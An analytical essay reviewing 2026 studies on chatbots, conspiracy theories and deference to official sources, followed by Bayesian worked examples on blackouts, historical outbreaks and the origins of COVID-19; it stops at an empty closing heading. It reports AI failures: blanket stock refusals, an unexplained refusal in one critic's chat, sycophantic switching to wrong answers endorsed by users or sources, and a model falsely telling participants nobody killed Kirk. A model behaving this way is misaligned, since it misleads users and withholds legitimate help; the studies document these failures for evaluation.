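*Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven chatbots responded to researchers posing as a "casually curious" user whose questions were based on conspiracy theories. The tests ran between October and December 2024 and covered two versions of ChatGPT, two of Grok-2 Mini, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Perplexity. Developers have since replaced these models with much more capable ones, so the results describe how chatbots behaved in late 2024.

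Five of the theories were old and concerned chemtrails, the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the 9/11 attacks, Barack Obama's birthplace and the "Great Replacement" of white people. The other four were spreading at the time: that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton, that Haitian immigrants were eating pets, that the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump was staged, and that Trump had rigged the 2024 election.

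The chatbots usually countered the theories with facts. They did so consistently for 9/11, Obama, chemtrails and the hurricane, but less consistently for the two theories involving Trump. They often presented conspiracy theories about Kennedy as if they were as credible as the official account. When asked whether Trump had rigged the election, Grok's "Fun Mode" joked that the smoke might mean a fire or just burnt toast. Gemini avoided 36 questions, mostly on political topics, with a stock reply.

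FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that companies had built guardrails for particular topics, especially racism and national traumas, and that these worked poorly on emerging theories. The hurricane theory is an exception, since it was only weeks old and the chatbots still rejected it firmly. Perhaps they didn't need a fact-check, because nobody can create a hurricane. People can stage a shooting, rig an election or sabotage a power grid, so a chatbot has to know something about the particular event to reject those claims.

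Leading questions made surprisingly little difference. The chatbots countered the theory in 78 percent of replies to leading questions, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?", and in 73 percent of replies to neutral ones. These results may differ from Suzgun and colleagues' because chatbots respond more cautiously to a blunt accusation than to a small factual error. That would fit GPT-4o's greater resistance to passages that alleged evil intentions.

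The audit can't show whether the chatbots were calibrated, because it counted firm disagreement as a good answer and included no surprising claims that were true. It would have counted ChatGPT's reply about Maduro as countering misinformation.

### Persuading people is not the same as being right

Chatbots can also talk people out of conspiracy theories within days of an event, when little evidence is available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one run 3 to 11 days after the July 2024 attempt on Trump's life and the other 6 to 8 days after Kirk's killing. The researchers analysed 472 people in the first and 1,042 in the second, all of whom held some conspiratorial belief about the event. Participants described their theory and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Half then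 discussed it with a version of Gemini, a quarter read a list of 15 facts about the event, and a quarter argued with Gemini about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

The conversation about the theory lowered confidence by 7.0 points more than the chat about pets in the Trump experiment, and by 7.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. It lowered confidence by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts. The list therefore lowered confidence by only about one point more than the chat about pets, which suggests that the discussion mattered more than the facts alone.

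When investigators knew almost nothing about the man who shot at Trump, the model relied less on facts and more on asking questions and stressing how much was still unknown. This is often a good approach in the first days after an incident. But Costello and colleagues had told the model to "very effectively persuade users to stop believing in conspiracy theories" and had given it information sorted into confirmed facts, debunked claims and open questions. The model therefore did not have to decide for itself which reports to believe or how probable a conspiracy was.

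A lower rating is an improvement only if the original rating was too high. Suppose the evidence after a blackout justifies a 20 percent chance of sabotage, and a user's estimate is also 20 percent. A chatbot that talked the user down to 13 percent would make that estimate worse, but it would score as well in this kind of experiment as one that lowered an unfounded belief from 70 to 63 percent. A test of calibration would need the model's own probabilities and some events in which the conspiracy was real.

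Costello and colleagues say they hope such debunking would fail against a real conspiracy, at least if evidence for it was available. Neither experiment could test this. They also warn that someone could use the same method to spread conspiracy theories.

In 34 conversations in the second experiment, the model told participants that nobody had murdered Kirk, even though the researchers had given it a list of confirmed facts about his death and allowed it to search the web. Only seven of those participants were among the 1,042 believers, and excluding them did not substantively change the immediate effects.

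## Do models give official sources too much weight?

After a blackout, the utility is often the first to name a cause. Suppose it announces a technical fault within two hours, before anyone has inspected the substation, and a chatbot then tells people that this was the cause. Some critics think chatbots do this because developers trained them to resist rumours and conspiracy theories, and they now overcorrect by giving official accounts more weight than the source's record and evidence warrant.

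If the utility's early statements have nearly always proved right, the chatbot should be fairly confident in this one, so accepting it isn't necessarily an overcorrection. Source deference, which means accepting a claim because of who supposedly made it, becomes excessive when a model would trust a utility just as much if the utility were often wrong or had something to hide. Most experiments on source deference use trivia, exam questions or invented facts, so they test whether models defer but not how deference affects their explanations of incidents.

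### Verified sources and confident users

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions with and without a note saying that "the verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. Seven of the models changed 45 to 88 percent of the answers they had gotten right without the note, with Grok 4.20 changing the largest share. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed only 0.6 percent, though the researchers could read only about 77 percent of its replies.

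The five models with public weights were also tested with four wordings of the note that differed in how authoritative they sounded. In every model, a hedged suggestion flipped the fewest answers and a "verified source" flipped the most, but the two wordings in between did not always come in the expected order.

Changing a correct answer can still be reasonable. GPT-5.4 got about 92 percent of the questions right without the note. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives its own a 92 percent probability and treats a verified source as right 95 percent of the time. The source's answer then has a probability of 62 percent, so the model should switch. But the model's confidence should be higher than 92 percent on easy questions, and nothing supported the word "verified", which anybody can put on a web page.

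For comparison, Kumar and Chopra had a user endorse the same wrong answers while claiming to be an expert. The table gives the change in the share of wrong answers, in percentage points, for five of the models:

| Model | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
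| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The effects of the source and the user were closer in size in the other three models. In Qwen3.5, for example, the user's effect was 85 percent as large as the source's.

Kumar and Chopra then looked inside the open models to see whether deference to sources and agreement with users are the same thing. They averaged a model's activations on prompts with the source's note and subtracted the average on prompts without it. The result is a direction, v, which represents how the note changes the model's internal state. They found a second direction for the user's claim in the same way. To remove a direction from the activations h, they calculated

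h′ = h − (h · v)v

where v has length 1. If the two behaviours were the same, removing either direction should reduce both equally. These are the changes in agreement with a wrong answer, in percentage points:

| Model | Direction removed | When a source endorsed it | When a user endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
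| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, each removal mainly affected the matching behaviour. The effects were only partly separate in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did. The two directions are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99, so the models may represent endorsements in mostly the same way regardless of who makes them.

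A second test shifted the activations on a source's note towards those for a user's claim, changing only the part that differs. This closed 55 to 61 percent of the gap in agreement without changing the text of the prompt. The evidence covers only these three models. In OLMo-2, removing a direction for the model's general assistant persona reduced deference to sources just as much, and in Gemma 4 the directions had no reliable effect.

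Training a chatbot not to give in to users could leave its deference to sources mostly unchanged. The chatbot might hold firm when a user insists that a blackout was sabotage, but still repeat a ministry's mistaken statement about the cause.

Removing deference altogether could be just as harmful. When Kumar and Chopra removed a general authority direction, Qwen3.5's agreement with wrong sources fell from 42.7 to 5.2 percent, and three other models' agreement fell by 16 to 30 points. But they did not test whether the models could still learn from correct sources, and a model that ignored every source would do very well on this measure.

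### Institutions, experts and repetition

When sources disagree, models tend to favor institutions. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that differed on one fact, such as the date of birth of a fictional person. They attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much this shifted the probability of each answer. Overall, the models favored government agencies most and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users last. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers.

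Nothing in the prompts showed which table was right, but when Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 4 percent. A model with this habit would side with either a ministry or a witness when it should say that it can't tell.

Repetition reversed the ranking. When a table from one social media user appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's table, with an average shift of 30 points. Two copies from two different users produced a shift of 34 points. But when a single copy carried both users' names, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's table.

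The models responded much more to the number of copies of a text than to the number of sources. Copied posts, like those about the November outages, or a widely reprinted official denial could therefore easily mislead them.

Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but not enough. Schuster and colleagues had more success training a small Gemma model to give the same answer with and without the repetition. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent and kept most of the model's original preferences between sources.

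In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) found that models' answers were also generally influenced more by senior people, whether those people were right or wrong. The study tested 11 models on exam questions in algebra, law and medicine. Each question was followed by a line stating which answer someone favoured. In medicine, that person ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician.

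A small version of DeepSeek-R1, for example, answered 54.3 percent of one set of medical questions correctly without help. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 35.6 points, compared with 1.9 points when a first-year student did. The physician's endorsement also made the model more confident, lowering the entropy of its answers by 0.26 (entropy is lower when the model concentrates its probability on fewer options). This average includes questions the model still got right, but it suggests that checking the model's confidence would give little warning of the error.

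Authority does not explain some of the results. Qwen-2.5-14B became 18 points more accurate on the same medical questions when the prompt included a first-year student's endorsement of a wrong answer. Simply adding a line to the prompt may have changed how the model answered.

### When deference pays

Trusting reliable sources is right on average, and a test in which the source is always wrong can't measure that benefit. Mammen and colleagues also tested correct endorsements, and a physician's raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 38.1 points. If the physician is right in a share p of cases, the average change in accuracy is

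38.1p − 35.6(1 − p)

Seeing the physician's answer raises the model's accuracy whenever the physician is right more than 48 percent of the time. With a physician who is right 90 percent of the time, the model's accuracy would rise from 54 to 85 percent, assuming the physician's mistakes are no more common on questions the model finds hard. Copying the physician every time would give 90 percent, so the model would be deferring slightly too little, even though it looks gullible when the physician is wrong.

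A similar argument applies to incidents. Investigators have logs, wreckage and witness accounts that a chatbot lacks, so a chatbot that regularly contradicted their findings would usually be wrong. But the argument for deferring to a press officer who speaks before the investigation has begun is much weaker. Schuster and colleagues regard trust in institutions as generally good, but they also note that outside interests can capture institutions.

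### Does trust follow the record?

A model with sound trust would defer more to sources that are usually right. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested this with multiple-choice questions in five languages. They told four models that a source had chosen a particular wrong option, and that this source was correct 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time. In another version, the source was simply "a subject expert". The table shows the percentage of previously correct answers that switched to the source's option:

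| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable | Subject expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 | 37.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 | 37.0 |

Gemma and Claude deferred much more to the most reliable source than to less reliable ones, while Qwen's deference did not vary with a source's stated track record. GPT-5.4's deference barely varied, and it may have deferred too little. It answered only 46 percent of the questions correctly without a hint, so a source that is right 90 percent of the time should have influenced its answers considerably, at least where it was unsure.

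All four models followed the unnamed expert more often than the source that had been right 90 percent of the time. This could be sensible if experts are right more often than that source, but the prompt gave no evidence that this one was. The result is consistent with models giving more weight to titles than to track records. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them rely more on the title.

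Very small models are worse at adjusting for a source's accuracy. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told two models with about 2 billion parameters how accurate a source was on four-option questions. A source that is right 25 percent of the time is only guessing and should have no influence, yet both models moved towards its answer. They moved towards the source's answer even when told it was never right. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 percent should have multiplied the source's effect on the odds by 361, but it multiplied the effect by about 4 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma.

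Thirteen larger models did little better with real news outlets. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked the models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that one of 132 outlets had given a different figure. How much the models changed their answers correlated at only .03 with the outlet's reliability and .07 with its popularity. Newer and larger models resisted false figures better, but did not favour reliable outlets more.

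Ashkinaze and colleagues found similar results when they told two of the models that a web search had confirmed the attribution. This suggests that the results weren't due only to reasonable doubt about a user's word on what a newspaper had printed.

The models had more information about the outlets' reliability than they used. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate an outlet's reliability first, the ratings correlated at .41 with the researchers' reliability scores. The changes in the models' answers then correlated at .46 with their own ratings, but still at only .09 with the researchers' scores. Asking a chatbot to rate a source before it reads the source's claim is easy and seems to help a little.

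These results are compatible with the preference for governments over strangers that Schuster and colleagues found. A model can respond to the type of source while paying little attention to how often that particular source is right. Such a model would treat a habitually dishonest ministry much like a careful one.

A source's interests should also affect how much weight it gets. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) describes vigilance as linking how far a listener's beliefs should move to the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. People do this to some extent. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people found scientific work less credible after learning it was privately funded.

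Guo and colleagues included one source with an obvious motive, "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". Both small models still moved slightly towards its answers, though much less than towards answers attributed to a dog. The other experiments here varied a source's status or accuracy, but not its interests. A better test for incidents would attribute the same statement to a utility that must pay compensation for its own faults and to an outside inspector. A chatbot should be more sceptical when the utility blames sabotage than when the inspector does. Officials sometimes have reasons to blame an enemy, so deferring to them too much can also make a chatbot too quick to suspect one.

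### Complaints about protected narratives

Other evidence comes from critics who have argued with chatbots about particular events. In *LLMs and Protected Narratives*, the blogger Hargadon (2026) gave Claude a method for investigating official accounts, which was to look for missing data, conflicts of interest and abandoned lines of inquiry, and then rank the possible explanations. When he asked Claude to apply the method to COVID vaccines, it refused and called the method "a conclusion machine", but said it would readily apply it to Russia's justifications for invading Ukraine.

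Hargadon argues that the difference lies in which account the surrounding culture protects. His best point is that a chatbot can list a hypothesis without endorsing it. For example, it can include sabotage as a possible cause of a blackout and give it a probability of 1 percent. If it refuses to mention sabotage, the user never sees that estimate.

His comparison does not show that Claude was deferring to officials. Russia's justifications are an official account too, and Claude was willing to question them. The evidence also differs, since researchers in many countries have studied the vaccines, while Russia's justifications come from one side in a war. Claude said only that it would investigate Russia.

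Claude argued that a large cover-up would need too many independent parties to stay silent. Hargadon answers that several allied governments wrongly agreed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Agreement among allies is weak evidence if they share intelligence and incentives, but rivals have reasons to expose each other, so their agreement is stronger evidence. In Hargadon's other examples, such as the sinking of the *Lusitania* and the My Lai massacre, officials also misled the public. A list of failures can't show how often official accounts fail, because it leaves out the ones that proved accurate.

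Claude conceded much of this over about three hours, but a model might give in to a persistent user whether or not the user was right. When Hargadon later used Claude through its API, the model listed the disputed vaccine claims and rated them weak. He acknowledges that the model version, the system prompt and the framing all differed between the two attempts.

In *Ideologies Embed Taboos Against Common Knowledge Formation*, Hoffman describes asking three chatbots about Iran's retaliation on the day that the United States and Israel struck Iran. Claude's analysis indicated that Iran had aimed at military targets and that debris and inaccurate missiles had caused the civilian damage. But according to Hoffman, Claude produced filler and an unsupported claim when it should have built on that conclusion. Grok spent about ten turns both affirming and denying that the targets were exclusively military.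 ChatGPT immediately gave the same answer as the others, without contradicting itself.

When Hoffman asked ChatGPT about cooking poultry, it worked out from official data that a temperature below the recommended 165°F was safe if the cook held it for long enough, but it kept returning to the official figure. He suggests that models can reach a conclusion that conflicts with an institutional account but struggle to reason from it afterwards.

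Readers who replied to the post offered a simpler explanation, that developers train models to be cautious about wars and food safety. That alone would not explain why Grok contradicted itself, although models also lose track of long conversations for ordinary reasons. One reader pointed out that the passage Hoffman challenged in Claude's reply was about Iran's crackdown on protesters, which has little to do with the targets of its missiles. Claude also wrote much of the analysis of its own behaviour, and a model's account of why it made a mistake is weak evidence about the cause.

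Conversations like these can show that a behaviour occurs and suggest what to test, but not how common it is or whether it happened because the account was official. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same question many times, keeping the evidence fixed and changing only who gave the account. They would also need cases where the official account was right, since a model that resists it in those cases is making a mistake.

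### Official accounts without a named source

A government can also influence a model through its training data, even when no official source appears in the prompt. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues compared how favourably models described governments in 37 countries, each with one dominant language. Where the press was less free, models tended to answer more favourably in the country's own language than in English. Because countries differ in many other ways, the researchers also ran an experiment in which they gave an open Llama model further training on media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80 percent of its answers in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

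This is closer to real official accounts than trivia is, but the questions were about leaders, institutions and politics, and none asked what caused an incident. If the effect carries over to incidents, a chatbot might favour a government's explanation of a blackout without naming the source, and the user would not know to discount it. A simple check would be to ask the same question in a second language. Different answers would suggest that the training text had influenced at least one of them, but would not show which was right.

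## How far should an official account move the estimate?

An official account's weight as evidence depends on what officials would have said under each possible cause. If a ministry would deny an attack whatever had happened, its denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate. The experiments on source deference varied the source and how often it was right, but a source's overall record is only a rough guide, because a ministry can be right about nearly every storm and still be unreliable about sabotage.

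Suppose the prior probability that an outage was deliberate is 10 percent. Within hours, the ministry announces that there is "no evidence of an attack". Suppose it would announce this after 60 percent of deliberate outages and 95 percent of the others. Of 1,000 such outages, 100 would be deliberate, and the announcement would follow 60 of them. It would also follow 855 of the other 900. The announcement therefore lowers the probability that the outage was deliberate from 10 percent to 60/915, or about 6.6 percent.

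The ministry might instead publish a technical report that blames a faulty relay and includes the logs, so outside engineers can check it. If such a report would appear after 10 percent of deliberate outages and 90 percent of other outages, the probability that the outage was deliberate falls to 10/820, or about 1.2 percent. The table adds two more cases. All the inputs are illustrative and could be very different for another ministry.

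| What officials do | Chance if deliberate (%) | Chance if not (%) | Probability of a deliberate cause afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say early on that there is no evidence of an attack | 60 | 95 | 6.6 |
| Publish a technical report with logs | 10 | 90 | 1.2 |
| Deny an attack as a matter of routine | 95 | 95 | 10 |
| Admit a mistake of their own | 1 | 30 | 0.4 |

If the ministry issues the early statement and later the report, the report probably covers everything the ministry knew when it made the statement. In that case the statement adds no evidence, and the estimate stays at 1.2 percent. Multiplying both ratios would then count the same evidence twice and give 0.8 percent.

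The early statement is weak evidence even if the ministry rarely lies, mainly because officials have had little time to check. Suppose that when the ministry speaks, it has found signs of an attack in only half of the deliberate cases, and that it hides them in a fifth of those. It then says "no evidence" truthfully in 50 percent of deliberate cases and falsely in another 10 percent, which add up to the 60 percent. The same statement from a perfectly honest ministry would lower the estimate to 5.5 percent instead of 6.6 percent.

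Silence can also be evidence. On the same figures, the ministry does not make the announcement after 40 percent of deliberate outages and only 5 percent of others, so its silence would raise the probability of a deliberate outage from 10 to 47 percent. This applies only once the ministry would normally have spoken, because nearly every ministry is silent ten minutes into a blackout.

### Oregon and Sverdlovsk

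Disease outbreaks are a useful test of this method because some official accounts of them have been badly wrong. In 1984, followers of the religious leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh gave people in Oregon *Salmonella* by deliberately contaminating restaurant salad bars. Health officials first suspected that food handlers had contaminated the food by accident. Rajneesh himself disclosed the attack about a year later. Chen, Chughtai and MacIntyre (2017) argue in *A Systematic Review of Risk Analysis Tools* that nobody would otherwise have recognised it.

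The first explanation was reasonable because food poisoning is common and deliberate poisoning is very rare. Any sick kitchen staff would have seemed to support it, but staff who ate from a poisoned salad bar would have become sick too.

The official account added little to what people could have worked out from the base rate. According to *Converging and emerging threats to health security*, public health agencies assume by default that epidemics are natural. Suppose an agency would call an outbreak natural in 95 percent of deliberate cases and 99 percent of natural ones. Its statement would lower a 10 percent prior that the outbreak was deliberate only to 9.6 percent. A chatbot that starts from a low base rate for attacks, then lowers its estimate a lot because officials called the outbreak natural, may be counting the same base rate twice.

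In 1979, an accidental release of anthrax from a military facility killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The government had a reason to hide the cause, and it blamed tainted meat. Most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the facility, which tainted meat would not explain, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible.

Tainted meat was a plausible explanation because people do catch anthrax from infected carcasses. But the Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting the accident would have meant admitting to a forbidden programme. The government had reason to blame meat whether or not meat was the cause, so its statement had a likelihood ratio close to 1. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* lists unexplained animal deaths as an early sign of several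 past releases, including anthrax. At Sverdlovsk, animal deaths could not have shown whether the cause was an accident or tainted meat, since tainted meat also comes from sick animals.

Sverdlovsk was a cover-up, but not of an attack. Under the definitions used here, an accidental release is a mundane cause, even when it happens at a weapons facility. The distinction matters when people catch officials lying. Suppose that, for an outbreak near a military laboratory, the priors are 90 percent for a natural origin, 9 percent for an accidental release and 1 percent for a deliberate one. Suppose also that officials would hide evidence in 5 percent of natural outbreaks, 80 percent of accidental releases and 50 percent of deliberate ones. Once someone discovers that they have hidden evidence, the probabilities are:

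- natural: 37 percent
- accidental release: 59 percent
- deliberate release: 4 percent

The lie makes an attack four times as likely as before, but an accident is still about 14 times as likely as an attack. Someone who left accidents off the list would put the probability of an attack at about 10 percent.

### Scoring an outbreak

Epidemiologists have tried to make this kind of judgement more systematic. Grunow and Finke published the most widely used method in *A procedure for differentiating between the intentional release of biological warfare agents* (2002). An investigator gives the outbreak 0 to 3 points on each of 11 criteria and multiplies the points by a weight of 1, 2 or 3:

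score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₁s₁₁

Here s is the number of points for a criterion and w is its weight. The criteria include whether anyone poses a known biological threat, how fast the disease is spreading, whether its timing, location or symptoms are unusual, and whether it is confined to one group of people. The maximum score is 54. An attack is "unlikely" up to 17 points, "doubtful" from 18 to 35, "likely" from 36 to 50 and "highly likely" above that. Two further criteria, including proof that someone released the agent as a weapon, are conclusive and don't count towards the score.

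Adding points can be a good way to apply Bayes' rule, because the log of the posterior odds is the log of the prior odds plus the log of each likelihood ratio. A scoring system would match this if its points were proportional to the log likelihood ratios and its cut-offs reflected the base rate. In Grunow and Finke's system, however, no criterion can score below 0, so evidence for a natural origin never subtracts points. Criteria such as rapid spread and high intensity also overlap, so one fact can score points twice.

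The scoring method was first applied to an outbreak of tularemia, a bacterial disease, in Kosovo in 1999 and 2000. The war had just ended, and people there wondered whether someone had released the bacteria on purpose. The score pointed to a natural outbreak. *Tularemia Outbreak Investigation in Kosovo* (2002) reports 327 confirmed cases in 21 of Kosovo's 29 municipalities. Investigators compared 46 affected households with 76 others, and the results pointed to food and water contaminated by rodents.

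War is a reason to raise the prior for a biological attack, but it can also make natural outbreaks more common by damaging houses and sanitation. If attacks and natural outbreaks both became five times as common, their relative odds would not change. Brackmann, Blasse and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use*, warn that outbreaks in conflict settings are especially likely to attract allegations of a biological attack.

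The method has a poor record of identifying attacks, the cases that matter most. Chen and colleagues found that it had correctly classified all five natural outbreaks on which researchers had tried it, but only three of eight "actual bioterrorism attacks". It would therefore return a verdict of "not an attack" for 5/8 of the attacks and all of the natural outbreaks. That verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.625, almost the same as the 0.63 for the ministry's early statement, and would lower a 10 percent prior to 6.5 percent.

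Those eight cases were not all attacks either. The 13 outbreaks in the review include Sverdlovsk, an accident that must be one of the eight because it isn't among the five natural outbreaks. So the method's target was "unnatural" outbreaks, a category that combines accidents with attacks. Five natural outbreaks are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. A method that flagged 45 percent of natural outbreaks as unnatural would still classify all five correctly about one time in 20.

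In *Recalibration of the Grunow–Finke Assessment Tool to Improve Performance* (2019), the same three researchers tried to make the tool catch the cases it had missed. They removed criteria, changed weights and added a criterion called "special insights", testing 238 versions on 11 outbreaks until one classified all of them correctly. That version also classified two further outbreaks correctly, one natural and one not. The perfect fit is weak evidence that the new version will work next time, because the researchers tried so many versions on so few outbreaks. Tossing a coin for each of the two further outbreaks would get both right one time in four.

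Chen and colleagues also criticize the scoring itself as subjective and slow, which is a serious drawback early in an outbreak. *Natural outbreaks and bioterrorism* argues that most of the criteria need careful analysis before anyone takes them as signs of an attack. The identity of the germ, for example, can mislead. Rajneesh's followers used a common *Salmonella* in their attack, and the Ebola virus, which is on official lists of dangerous agents, caused a natural epidemic in West Africa.

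In post-war Kosovo, a credible finding that nobody had released the bacteria was useful in itself. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that recognising natural outbreaks has no practical use, on the grounds that health authorities already assume outbreaks are natural.

### Where did COVID-19 come from?

The origin of COVID-19 is the best-known dispute of this kind, and no official account has settled it. The virus may have spread naturally from animals to people. It may have infected someone through a research accident, either in a laboratory or during sample collection. Or somebody may have released it on purpose.

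The serious disagreement is between the first two. American intelligence agencies agree that nobody developed the virus as a biological weapon, according to Fortune's *Declassified report shows Covid-19 origins remain a mystery* (2023). The World Health Organization's advisers considered four hypotheses, none of them a deliberate release. The closest was that scientists had deliberately altered the virus and it then escaped by accident. The advisers found no scientific evidence favouring this over natural mutation and recombination.

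Public debate often merges these possibilities. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes the Trump administration as saying the virus leaked from a laboratory "either accidentally or intentionally". A chatbot asked whether COVID-19 "came from a lab" should specify which possibility it means, because evidence for an accident is not evidence for an attack.

A memo dated 17 January 2025 sets out the positions of the American agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, released it in June 2026 in response to a lawsuit by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. ODNI withheld parts of the memo, as it explained in its covering letter (ODNI, 2026). The table combines the group's account, *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, with the levels of confidence the agencies had stated by then.

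| Body | Origin it considers more likely | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Laboratory | Moderate (2021) |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low (2023) |
| CIA | Laboratory | Low (2025) |
| National Intelligence Council and four other agencies | Natural | Low (2021) |

Two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgements by January 2025, but ODNI blacked out their names, so some of these levels may be out of date.

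In intelligence assessments, "confidence" describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgement, not the probability that the judgement is true. An agency can therefore think a laboratory accident likely and have low confidence in that view. The agencies also share much of their evidence, so their positions in the table should not be counted as independent votes. According to CBS News, officials said the CIA had reached its new position from the same data, with no "smoking gun". Outsiders therefore learn how the CIA's analysts now weigh that data, which should move an estimate somewhat, but much less than new evidence would.

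The World Health Organization's 27-member advisory group spent more than three years investigating where SARS-CoV-2 came from. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) concludes that the available scientific data best support a natural origin, but it gives no probability. The group could neither prove nor rule out a laboratory accident because it had not received the information it needed. In *COVID's origins*, published in Nature in February 2026, 23 of the original members restated that most of the peer-reviewed evidence favours an animal origin, without certainty about when, where or how the virus reached people.

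Governments have been much more certain. Since 2025, the White House has had a page called *Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19*. In a June 2026 statement in *Press Releases 2026*, ODNI said that research in Wuhan was "now widely viewed" as the source of an unintentional leak. This is a claim about opinion, and ODNI gave no level of confidence. In an April 2025 white paper, China's government blamed imported products and declared the work on origins in China finished. The WHO advisers found no new evidence in the paper.

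The Chinese and American governments' statements should hardly move anyone's estimate. China's government would probably deny a laboratory accident whether or not one had happened. The American administration had political reasons to assert one, so its statements carry weight only to the extent that it would have said something else if the evidence had pointed to animals.

China's refusal to share information is harder to interpret. WHO (2025) asked for laboratory records, hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, and details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and China provided none of them. Withholding only the laboratory records would be more suspicious, because a government hiding a laboratory accident would have a motive to release anything that pointed to the markets. A general habit of secrecy, or embarrassment about the wildlife trade, would explain the refusals about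 as well as an accident would. Bannan (2026), in *Assessing the Origin of the COVID19 Pandemic Is Still Important*, adds that Wuhan's police suppressed exchanges between doctors early in the outbreak. Local officials might have done that after either an accident or a natural outbreak, so the suppression is weak evidence for either origin.

### Very large likelihood ratios

The main scientific case for a natural origin comes from two papers in *Science* in 2022 and one in *Cell* in 2024. The *Science* papers found that the earliest known cases clustered around the Huanan market in Wuhan. The *Cell* paper found traces of the virus and of animals that can catch it in the same part of the market, but nobody has found an infected animal there.

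Michael Worobey, who worked on these papers, told NPR in 2022 that the chance of a coincidence, in which the virus came from a laboratory but the first cluster appeared at the market, was "1 in 10,000". This is easy to misread as a 1 in 10,000 chance that the virus came from a laboratory. If it is the probability of the cluster given a laboratory origin, the likelihood ratio also depends on the probability of the cluster given a natural origin. If that is one half, the ratio is 5,000 in favour of a natural origin.

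A ratio that large is reliable only if the data behind it are, and early investigators may have looked for cases mainly around the market. Weissman (2026), in *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable*, argues that several lines of evidence point to an earlier introduction elsewhere. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the search was skewed enough to produce a cluster at the market wherever the virus came from. The probability of the cluster is then about 10 percent for a laboratory origin (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0001) and 55 percent for a natural one (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). The ratio drops from 5,000 to 5.5. Starting from even odds, the probability of a laboratory origin would be 15 percent instead of 0.02 percent.

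The 10 percent is an assumption, and researchers who think they have ruled out such a bias would use a much smaller figure. But even a 1 percent chance would bring the ratio down to about 50.

The same caution applies to calculations that favour a laboratory. Weissman's *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (2026) compares a broad natural hypothesis with a specific kind of research accident, defined by earlier work and grant proposals. It considers the type of virus, the city, the lack of known earlier hosts, an unusual early pattern of evolution and two features of the genetic sequence. Weissman finds that the odds strongly favour the research accident, and still favour it fairly strongly after allowing for uncertainty about the prior.

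If each of the six clues were three times as likely under a research accident as otherwise, together they would multiply the odds of an accident by 729 if they were independent, but by only 81 if overlaps left four independent clues. A specific hypothesis also tends to fit the evidence better than a broad one, but, as with the smuggler, it must have a lower prior.

The lack of known earlier hosts is only weak evidence against a natural origin, because the WHO advisers say nobody has done the necessary tracing back through the farms and traders that supplied the market.

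Weissman's main clues exclude the market cluster, while Worobey's figure depends on it. The two sides therefore disagree largely about which evidence is reliable enough to use, and combining their estimates would not resolve that. A chatbot asked today could reasonably say that most published science favours a natural origin, that a research accident remains possible and that a deliberate release is far less likely than either. If it gives percentages, it should say how much they depend on trusting the record of early cases.

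### How often are first accounts wrong?

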